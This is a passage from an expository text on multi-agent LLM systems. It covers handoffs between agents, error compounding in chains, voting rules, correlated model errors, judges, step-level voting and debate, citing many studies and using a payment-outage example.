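In a chain, either all agents return their results to the orchestrator, which writes the next assignment, or each agent hands its work directly to the next.

Whether agents pass work through an orchestrator or directly to each other matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the log agent reports database timeouts and also mentions an expired security certificate. The second agent hypothesizes that the database is at fault, and the third tests this hypothesis and finds that it fails. An orchestrator still has the log agent's report and can try the certificate next. In a direct chain, the testing agent has only the database hypothesis, and no agent has the whole state of the investigation. However, an orchestrator requires two transfers per step instead of one, and its context fills up with reports.

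The agent that divides the work is a single point of failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that subagents generally can't see the full task, so a bad division of the work affects all of them.

A subagent also does not automatically receive what the orchestrator knows. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined 292 builds in which an orchestrator passed coding work to a subagent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for its context. In 29 of them, about 10%, the orchestrator had a required detail and never passed it on. This count is a minimum, because the study classified details that arrived after the subagent had written the code as the subagent's error. On compliance reviews, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. Harder tasks may explain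 some of that gap, since they have more details to lose.

One remedy is to standardize the information passed on. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), whoever manages a subtask always receives the original task, the subtask's goal, descriptions of the larger parts it belongs to, and summaries of the results it depends on.

### What a handoff has to carry

Passing on finished files isn't enough for another agent to take over the work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 software repairs and had a second agent take over from the same files. They varied only the information the second agent received about the first one's work. In the results below, both agents used the model Qwen, and an event is one action or one tool result.

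| What the successor received | Median events | Tokens read | Repairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Files and the full log of events | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Files and a free-form summary | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Files and a structured note | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

Successors given any account of the earlier work needed roughly half the effort of those given only the files, which had to rediscover what their predecessors had changed, tested and seen fail. The effect on success was smaller, and for two of the three successor models the gains from notes could be due to chance. The success rates overstate how well successors finish incomplete repairs, because 61 of the 181 repairs were already complete at the handoff and only had to be left alone. Of the 110 that needed finishing, successors with only the files solved between 14%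 and 24%, depending on the model.

The structured note had fixed fields for changed files, test evidence, uncertainties, the risk of undoing changes and how to verify the result. A program filled in some fields from the logs, so the first agent could not omit them. Yet these notes did no better than free-form summaries. The content of a handoff seems to matter more than its layout, at least for repairs like these.

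Some content needs more protection than the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied requirements that forbid an action until someone has met a condition. In the payment case, the rule might be that nobody withdraws the release until the database team confirms that the old version can read the new tables. A handoff has to carry four things about such a rule:

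- the stop itself (do not withdraw yet)
- the missing condition (confirmation about the tables)
- who can supply it (the database team)
- what to do meanwhile (send payments through the backup processor)

If an agent writes only "The database team has yet to confirm compatibility" in its handoff, it mentions the subject but leaves out the instruction to stop. The next agent may read the sentence as background and go ahead.

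In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one model call correctly identified the approval requirement, a second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy. When the second call copied the requirement unchanged, the third never chose a forbidden action. After a simulated series of compressions, 97% of handoffs no longer contained an effective instruction to stop, and the third call chose a forbidden action 32% of the time. When handoffs left the approval for a later agent to sort out, fewer had lost the instruction (77%), but the third call chose a forbidden action more often (61%).

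These conditions were designed to stress-test the requirement, and the acting model was told not to let mere caveats stop it, so real workflows may do better. The damage is also easy to repair. When Sun and colleagues restored all four items to 64 of the damaged handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. Telling the acting agent to check authorisation reduced them to 1.6%, but left the handoff damaged for any later reader.

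### What summaries lose along a chain

A summary can only include what its writer knows is important. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured the consequences in 56 small text games with hidden rules. One game has dials, buttons and lamps, and the player has to discover that the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 5 by how far the player gets. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, and models that receive them nearly always do well.

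Liu compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. With four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done on its fourth attempt, and the other two chains were further behind. Between 19% and 48% of what a model could learn from its own history was lost in the chain.

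To find the cause, Liu changed one thing at a time. The table gives the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in the later attempts, on the ten games where its chain lost most:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each agent gets a note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Each agent gets a note written from the record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| Each agent gets the full record and no note | 4.29 |
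| One agent plays every attempt | 4.24 |

Changing agents did not lower the score, since a new agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played throughout. Cutting the record to 300 characters a single time lowered the score by 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.8 points, about 70% of the total loss. The share due to this rewriting was about 60% across all 56 games, and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra on its own ten worst games.

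According to Liu, a rule that takes several attempts to discover exists at first only as scattered observations. Each agent leaves these out of its note because their importance isn't yet clear, so a later agent can't put them together. The scores fit this account. The chain lost almost nothing in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two attempts. Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, presumably because the note then had room for observations as well as conclusions.

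The same could happen in the payment investigation. One agent sees that failures come in bursts and another sees that a cleanup job runs every ten minutes, but neither fact looks important alone. If both agents report only their conclusions, nobody will connect the two. Liu therefore recommends keeping the full record outside the agents' contexts and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This also guards against the errors that Zhu and colleagues warn about, which nobody can repair once the original history is gone. However, the writer then has to read a record that grows with every step and may eventually exceed its context. The games are artificial, so the size of the loss won't carry over to software work, though the mechanism probably will. Each handoff can lose information that a single agent would have kept, which is one reason teams can do worse than one agent on strictly sequential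 work.

### The reliability of a chain

If a chain of *n* steps succeeds only when every step does, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chain succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With ten steps and a 95% success rate per step, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time.

Now add a checker after each step that catches a fraction *c* of errors, and assume that someone corrects every error it catches. A step then fails only if the worker makes a mistake and the checker misses it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). The chain succeeds with probability

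[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, each step fails 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of the time, and the ten-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Having several agents vote on each step, which the next section covers, can also reduce the failure rate per step.

Small improvements in the success rate of each step allow much longer chains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to show that a chain can have ln *s* / ln *p* steps before its chance of success falls to a given level *s*, where *p* is each step's chance of success. A chain can have 13 steps and still succeed more than half the time if *p* is 95%, or 68 steps if *p* is 99%.

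In practice, checking can remove fewer errors than the formula predicts, for at least two reasons. A caught error may go uncorrected, and the checker may share the worker's blind spots. For example, the 80% figure might come from tests on ordinary slips, while half of the worker's actual errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares. The checker then catches none of that half and 80% of the other, or 40% of all errors.

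| Checker | Failure per step | Ten-step chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| Catches 80%, all corrected | 1% | 90% |
| Catches 80%, two-thirds of those corrected | 2.3% | 79% |
| Catches 80% of half the errors and none of the rest | 3% | 74% |

A worker and a checker that run on the same model are likely to share blind spots, as Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report. A test that runs the code, or a query that counts the open database connections, doesn't have this problem.

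The formula also assumes that steps fail independently, and researchers disagree about what happens when they don't. If each step's error rate stays the same, correlated errors make a long chain more reliable than the formula predicts, although *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that they make it less reliable. For example, if two steps each fail 5% of the time, both succeed in 90.25% of runs when they fail independently, but in 95% when they always fail together, because the failures fall in the same runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same point and also shows that errors do cluster. In its reasoning traces, models made an error on 8.9% of steps that followed an error and on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one. The formula is exact regardless of correlation if it multiplies the success rates that each step has when every earlier step was right.

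Measured chains can succeed far more often than the simple formula *pⁿ* predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, a test of long series of requests to business software, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found that 19 models passed 93% of single subtasks on average. Multiplying each model's rates predicts that about 41% of chains of 20 subtasks would succeed, but about 74% did. The comparison rather favors the chains, because successful runs typically needed only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, the grader did not check every intermediate result, and the 74% leaves out chains that no model ever passed. The result is a good reason not to use *pⁿ* as a forecast, but it doesn't show that teams avoid compounding errors, since the test used single agents with no handoffs.

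### Early errors and where to check for them

In the formula, each error has only one chance of being caught, at the step where it occurs. The nine later checkers will all miss a mistake made at step one if each checks only whether a step follows from its input.

Reid and colleagues' 2025 report describes an imaginary factory in which one agent's error passes to another. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, which is the correct response to the forecast it received.

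Errors also become harder to recognise as agents build on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested four agents working in sequence. The first extracted figures from company accounts, the second calculated growth rates, the third wrote a report and the fourth reviewed it. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, without the source documents, spotted 72% of the errors in that output and 51% in the last agent's, where a false cost figure might have become a paragraph about supply problems.

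In a second experiment, a simple program checked the numbers. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than method, but their design exaggerates the difference. The final check could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also passed on corrections. Singh and Pawar also planted every error after the first step, which makes the first check look especially valuable. Checking a number before other agents use it is still sensible, but catching errors is not enough. In a third of the cases the program caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not use the right one.

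Repeating a failed step doesn't help if the cause is earlier in the chain. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in chains of arithmetic steps. When a tool broke, Claude did the calculation itself and the chain recovered. When the context contained false information, retrying produced the same wrong answer. Each hidden fault spoiled an average of 0.9 later steps in a three-step chain and 4.7 in a seven-step chain, though in arithmetic a wrong number makes later results wrong almost by definition.

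Early errors appear to be common in practice too. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures in chains of a planner, an executor and a critic to a flawed plan in the first step. The risk depended on the task. GPT-4o introduced errors into 11% of its plans for code generation but 40% of those for a set of exam questions.

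Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Claude to read each one in full. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover after such evidence appears. Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reader looking for this unused evidence could have found most of the faults, but they did not test one. In the payment case, that reader would compare the current hypothesis with the original logs, metrics and traces instead of relying on the last agent's summary of them.

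## Separate analysis followed by a vote

Collective delegation has several agents each answer the whole question from the start, so that the others can outvote an agent that makes a mistake. With an independent reader, one agent answers first and the reader can then catch its mistakes.

### From question to decision

In the payment case, five agents answer the same question in separate contexts. The harness holds back every answer until all five have arrived, because agents that see earlier votes may follow them. The orchestrator then groups answers that mean the same thing, counts each group and breaks any tie.

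Matching answers is easy when agents choose from a list and harder when they write freely. Suppose three agents answer "connection leak in the new version", "the release never closes database connections" and "a bug in the 14:00 release exhausts the database", while two answer "bank outage". A program that compares exact wording would give the first three answers one vote each, so "bank outage" would win with two. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close together. How close they must be is a matter of judgement, and a limit that is too loose could group a leak in the new version with a leak in the old one.

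An odd number of agents prevents ties between two options (Tillmann, 2025, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*), but five agents can still split 2–2–1 among three. Kaesberg (2024) built a framework, described in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, in which tied agents discuss the question for another round and vote again. If there is still no winner when the rounds run out, the first agent's answer stands. For the payment service, it would be more sensible to agree in advance that a tie goes to whichever action is easier to reverse.

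### Voting rules

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares four voting rules. In simple voting, each agent votes for one option. In ranked voting, each agent ranks all the options, and the option with the best total rank wins. In approval voting, each agent votes for as many options as it likes. In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the options.

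These rules can choose different winners from the same opinions. Suppose the company can withdraw the release, keep it and send payments through a backup processor, or wait. Three agents blame the release. They rank withdrawal first, the backup second and waiting third. They approve of the first two options, and they give withdrawal 20 points and the backup 5. The other two agents blame the bank or the network. They rank the backup first, waiting second and withdrawal third. They approve only of the backup, and they give the backup 15 points and waiting 10.

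| Option | Simple votes | Sum of ranks (lowest wins) | Approvals | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the release | **3** | 9 | 3 | **60** |
| Use the backup processor | 2 | **8** | **5** | 45 |
| Wait | 0 | 13 | 0 | 20 |

Withdrawal wins the simple and cumulative votes, and the backup wins the other two. The ranked result also depends on "wait", which no agent put first. If the orchestrator removes that option, the rank sums become 7 for withdrawal and 8 for the backup, and withdrawal wins. Tillmann points out that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that a third option should not affect the group's choice between the other two.

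When a question has a right answer, developers can test which voting rule finds it most often. Kaesberg and colleagues compared rules on six sets of questions using a small model, Llama 3 8B. The agents discussed each question before voting, so their votes were not independent. Simple, ranked and cumulative voting had average scores between 46% and 48%, too close to show that one was better. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved every option. These results give little reason to use anything more elaborate than a simple vote.

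### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, each voter is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of *n*. For five agents that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 16.8%, that exactly four are right 36.0%, and that exactly three are right 30.9%. The total is about 84%. As *n* grows, the probability approaches 100% if *p* is above one half and zero if *p* is below it. Voting therefore makes bad voters worse, and five agents that are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 32% of the time.

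In the last column of the table, the agents' errors are no longer assumed to be independent. In 60% of cases, all the agents give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. In the other 40%, they err independently.

| Agents | Each right 70%, independent | Each right 40%, independent | Each right 70%, shared draw in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 73% |
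| 5 | 84% | 32% | 75% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 79% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 82% |

With a shared draw, even infinitely many agents are right only 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82% of the time, which is worse than five independent agents. In the other 18% of cases, every agent makes the same mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If what the voters share never makes them more likely to be wrong than right, the majority vote still converges on the truth as voters are added, though more slowly. If it sometimes makes them more likely to be wrong, some errors remain however many voters there are.

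How likely a majority is to be right also depends on its size. If the agents are independent and each is right with probability *p*, a majority with a margin of *m* votes is right with probability *pᵐ* / (*pᵐ* + (1 − *p*)ᵐ). In the payment case, three agents voted to withdraw the release and two to keep it. If each agent is right 70% of the time, that 3–2 majority is no more reliable than a single agent. A 4–1 majority would be right 93% of the time and a unanimous one 99%. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), fourteen independent advisers with the same 70% accuracy have a 94% chance of a correct majority before they vote, but only 84.5% if the vote is 8–6.

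When agents share mistakes, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. With the shared draw from the table, a unanimous vote of five is right 73% of the time instead of 99%, because in most unanimous votes the five agents are repeating a single draw.

Shared errors also limit what a company can gain by changing the number of votes an action requires. If failing to withdraw a bad release is worse than withdrawing a good one, the company might require only two votes out of five for withdrawal instead of three. With independent agents, this cuts the chance of missing a bad release from 16% to 3%, but raises the chance of withdrawing a good one from 16% to 47%. With the shared draw, the chance of missing a bad release falls only from 25% to 19%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of such dependence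 to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and used it to choose thresholds when one mistake is more harmful than the other.

### Votes from copies of one model

A swarm often runs on a single model, and copies of a model can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each agent could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects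 ran into similar failures, though they could have warned each other.

Anthropic calls such agents "low variance". They differ only in their model, harness and context, so when these match, the agents make many of the same choices. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different histories and run on different models. Its examples are anecdotes with no human comparison group, and agents that pick the same branch name haven't made a mistake. But a vote deliberately gives every agent the same question and evidence, and those are the conditions under which Anthropic expects them to act alike.

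Researchers often express this as an effective number of votes. If *n* voters' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. The figure describes how much the share of votes varies, and it doesn't determine accuracy. The shared-draw agents above have a correlation of 0.6, so they are never worth more than 1.7 votes, yet a large group of them does better than three independent agents.

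Extra votes can add almost nothing. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, found a correlation of 0.96 among three separate calls, which makes them worth only 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single call, while independent calls would have been expected to reach 64.9%. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues took the most common of five answers to each of 2,450 medical questions. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 41.1%, with five times as many answers to generate. They had set the model to vary its output as little as possible, which probably reduced the gain. Marjanović and colleagues found a larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score was 29.4% for a single answer from one model and 32.2% for a vote among five answers from one model.

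Voting corrects random errors but reinforces consistent ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had one model check nine times whether pieces of work met each of many criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of the nine checks were wrong, so the majority vote was wrong too. Individual checks of these criteria were correct 10.5% of the time, which shows that the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

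*Model Capability Dominates* found that telling each agent to reason in a different way, for example by starting from small cases or working backwards, did not help in a mathematics competition.

### Mixing different models

Another remedy is to use models from different companies, but these often make the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models in one collection and 349 in another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection and 42% in the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but it harms a vote whatever the cause. Models agreed more on their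 errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them is less likely to correct the mistakes they do make.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models choosing from a short list, one will often be right by luck, so the study goes too far in taking this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer.

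*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, and Kohli included many items on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and the correlation could be lower for questions with a definite answer, such as which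 program leaked the connections. However, a separate test, in which the models chose the better of two responses, gave a similar figure of 2.0 votes.

| Kohli's test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| First set of sentence pairs | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Second set of sentence pairs | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the panel, since Kohli identified the best judge from the same results. Qwen3-32B was best on the first test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a company that chose one model in advance could easily have chosen the wrong one. When nobody knows which model is best, a mixed panel reduces the risk of relying on a weak one, but it rarely beats the best model by much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

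Weaker models can also make a vote less accurate, even when their errors are independent. If one agent is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 79% of the time, slightly less than the first agent alone. If the two weaker agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 83% of the time. Adding weaker models therefore helps only when the gain from having voters who make different mistakes outweighs the loss from their lower accuracy.

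That probably explains much of what Marjanović and colleagues found when they combined up to 23 models, from very small to very large, on three sets of hard science questions. They chose the groups in eight ways, including by size, accuracy and how much the models' errors differed. Adding models nearly always lowered the score, usually below that of the best model in the group. Only groups from a single family, such as Gemma 4, sometimes did better than their best member. Two versions of Llama trained for physics and chemistry did worse in those subjects than the general version.

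*Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, proposes a two-stage vote to stop several near-identical models from dominating a panel. The models within each family vote first, and then the families vote. This works best when the families differ in size and each family is right more often than not.

### Letting a judge choose

A judge agent reads the reasoning behind each answer, so it can choose a correct minority answer that would lose a vote. In the payment case, a judge might side with the one agent that blames the bank if only that agent cites a fault notice from the bank. Judges can pick one of the answers or, as in Kaesberg's framework, write a new one based on all of them. Either way, one agent makes the decision, and Tillmann warns that the judge's bias, such as a preference for answers in a certain position, then directly affects the result.

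Ji and colleagues compared voting with judging on 81,390 sets of eight answers to questions from five tests. A judge ranked the answers in each set. The most common answer was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0% of the time. Combining the two worked best, at about 70.9%. The combined method gives more weight to answers the judge ranks higher and adds up the weights of identical answers.

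The judge helped most when correct answers were present but outnumbered. When more than about five-eighths of a model's attempts at a question were correct, the judge lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, because it sometimes overruled a majority that was already right. When correct answers were very rare, the judge tended to rank them below wrong ones. Its advantage also shrank as the number of answers grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to zero with 16. These results may slightly overstate the judge's benefit. To get varied answers, Ji and colleagues asked the model to consider a different option on each attempt, which may have split the vote more than ordinary prompting would.

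A weak judge can be less accurate than a majority vote. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge with full authority over four answers was right on three of 30 questions (10%), while a majority vote was right on six (20%). With so few questions, the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure its size. A company should test a judge on answers from the agents it will judge.

### Voting at every small step

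Agents can also vote on each step of a task, to catch mistakes before they carry over to the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. In the paper's system, MAKER, each agent makes a single move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position.

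MAKER keeps asking for answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), the same formula as for a majority with a margin of *k*. A task with *s* steps then succeeds with probability

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If each answer is right 99% of the time, a million-step chain has almost no chance of succeeding without voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chain succeeds about 36% of the time, and with a lead of four, about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of model calls grows roughly as *s* ln *s*.

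Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, with a lead of three, and completed the whole puzzle without an error. The method requires that:

- someone can divide the task into very small steps in advance
- at each step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one
- a program can tell when two answers match
- the model doesn't keep making the same mistake at the same step.

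The puzzle meets the first three conditions unusually well. The agents were given the strategy, and a short ordinary program could have solved the puzzle.

The fourth condition is the hardest to guarantee. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times, but one step in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that both are signs of confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

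Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show what happens when the fourth condition fails. They tested step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most steps were easy, but on a few "hard steps" the models were wrong more than half the time. More votes only confirmed the wrong move, and because each agent saw only the current position, no later agent could correct it. With o4-mini, voting failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side, the shortest of which takes 168 moves. That is far fewer than a million steps, so the difficulty of the hardest step matters more than the number of steps.

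Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), looks further ahead when the votes on a step disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and each prediction counts as a vote on the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side. But LEAD accepts any unanimous first vote without looking ahead, so it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which suggests that mixing models may help more here than it did on exam questions, though they did not test this.

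In the payment investigation, agents could vote on whether each failed payment reached the database, since the answer is yes or no and the traces contain the evidence. A vote on the cause of the failure is riskier, because one misleading log line could lead every agent to the same wrong conclusion.

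## Reaching agreement by discussion and negotiation

If a misleading log line leads most of the agents to the same wrong answer, a majority vote will select that answer. Discussion before the vote gives them a chance to correct the mistake, because an agent that has spotted it can explain it to the others. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, though the agents don't have to argue for opposite sides.

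### A debate, round by round

In the usual protocol, as Choi, Zhu and Li describe it in *Debate or Vote* (2025), all the agents revise their answers at the same time. For the payment failure, a debate might go like this:

1. Five agents answer alone and split as before: three blame the release, one the bank and one the network.
2. The harness sends every agent the others' answers and reasons. One agent reports that open database connections have climbed since 14:01. The agent that blames the bank cites a fault notice on the bank's website.
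3. Every agent writes a new answer. The one that blamed the network decides that a shortage of free connections explains the timeouts it saw, and switches. Four agents now blame the release.
4. The harness checks whether enough agents agree. If not, it starts another round of exchange and revision.
5. After a set number of rounds, a fallback settles the matter. It could be a vote, a judge or a referral to a person.

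Two rounds of revision triple the number of model calls, and the later calls cost more, because each agent has to read everyone's answers.

Agents in a discussion can easily lose the chance to form their own answers independently. In the default setup of Kaesberg and colleagues, agents speak in turn, so the second has read the first one's answer before forming its own. Having every agent draft an answer alone first raised scores by up to 3.3%. Having agents refine their answers repeatedly with limited communication raised scores by up to 7.4%. These are the best results rather than the averages, but both suggest that protecting the agents' independence helps.

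A debate can end in a vote, or it can continue until enough agents support one answer, which is called consensus. The required level of support varies:

| Rule | Support needed | Out of five agents | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half | 3 | The agents split 2–2–1 among three diagnoses |
| Supermajority | More than two-thirds | 4 | Two agents hold out against three |
| Unanimity | Everyone | 5 | One agent never gives way |

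Any of these rules can also stall because agents revise at the same time. If two agents persuade each other, they swap positions, and each position has as many supporters as before.

While the agents argue about the payment service, the release keeps running and a third of payments keep failing. If withdrawing the release requires unanimity, any one agent can keep it in place. The company can reduce this risk by choosing a fallback that suits the emergency, or by lowering the threshold as time runs out. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents need unanimity at first, but a supermajority is enough at the turn limit.

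### Consensus compared with voting

Kaesberg and colleagues compared the three consensus rules with the four voting rules from the previous section. Three agents, each with an automatically generated expert persona, discussed each question for up to five turns. The table gives average scores with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which usually failed to produce a decision. The single agent reasoned step by step before answering.

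| Task | Single agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus did better than voting on the three knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, but worse on the three reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents have to agree on the same statement, while voting lets agents follow different lines of reasoning to the end.

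The second half of that explanation has weak support. Voting and consensus scored nearly the same on the multi-step questions, so the whole reasoning advantage comes from two tasks. On the murder mysteries, voting nearly doubled a single agent's score, while consensus left it unchanged. A difference that large suggests that something besides reasoning quality was involved, perhaps how each rule turned a long discussion into one definite answer.

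The decision rules also changed how long the agents talked. Agents could vote only after the third turn but could end the debate by consensus at any time, and debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus. In a separate test with simple voting, longer discussions slightly lowered accuracy and extra agents slightly raised it. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule, and voting might have done better on the knowledge tasks if the agents had voted sooner.

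The three consensus rules gave similar scores, which is not very surprising because two of them were the same if taken literally. Kaesberg and colleagues define a supermajority as more than 66%, and two out of three agents is 66.7%, so a supermajority required only as many agents as a simple majority.

The results on unanswerable reading questions are more relevant to the payment case. Agents were supposed to recognise that the text contained no answer. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and unanimity did best. A strict rule seems to make a group more reluctant to commit to an answer, which is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than none.

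Kaesberg's thesis reports the same split between knowledge and reasoning, but it comes from the same project and uses the same framework, so it isn't independent confirmation. The thesis also tests having a single agent challenge the group's final answer. The challenger could often tell that an answer was wrong but couldn't improve it directly. A challenge is therefore more useful for reopening a discussion than for supplying a replacement answer.

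### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

The agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' study always talked before they voted, so the results can't show whether the talking helped. Choi and colleagues separated the effects of talking and voting. They argue that most of the benefit of debate comes from having several answers to vote on, and they prove a theorem that would explain this.

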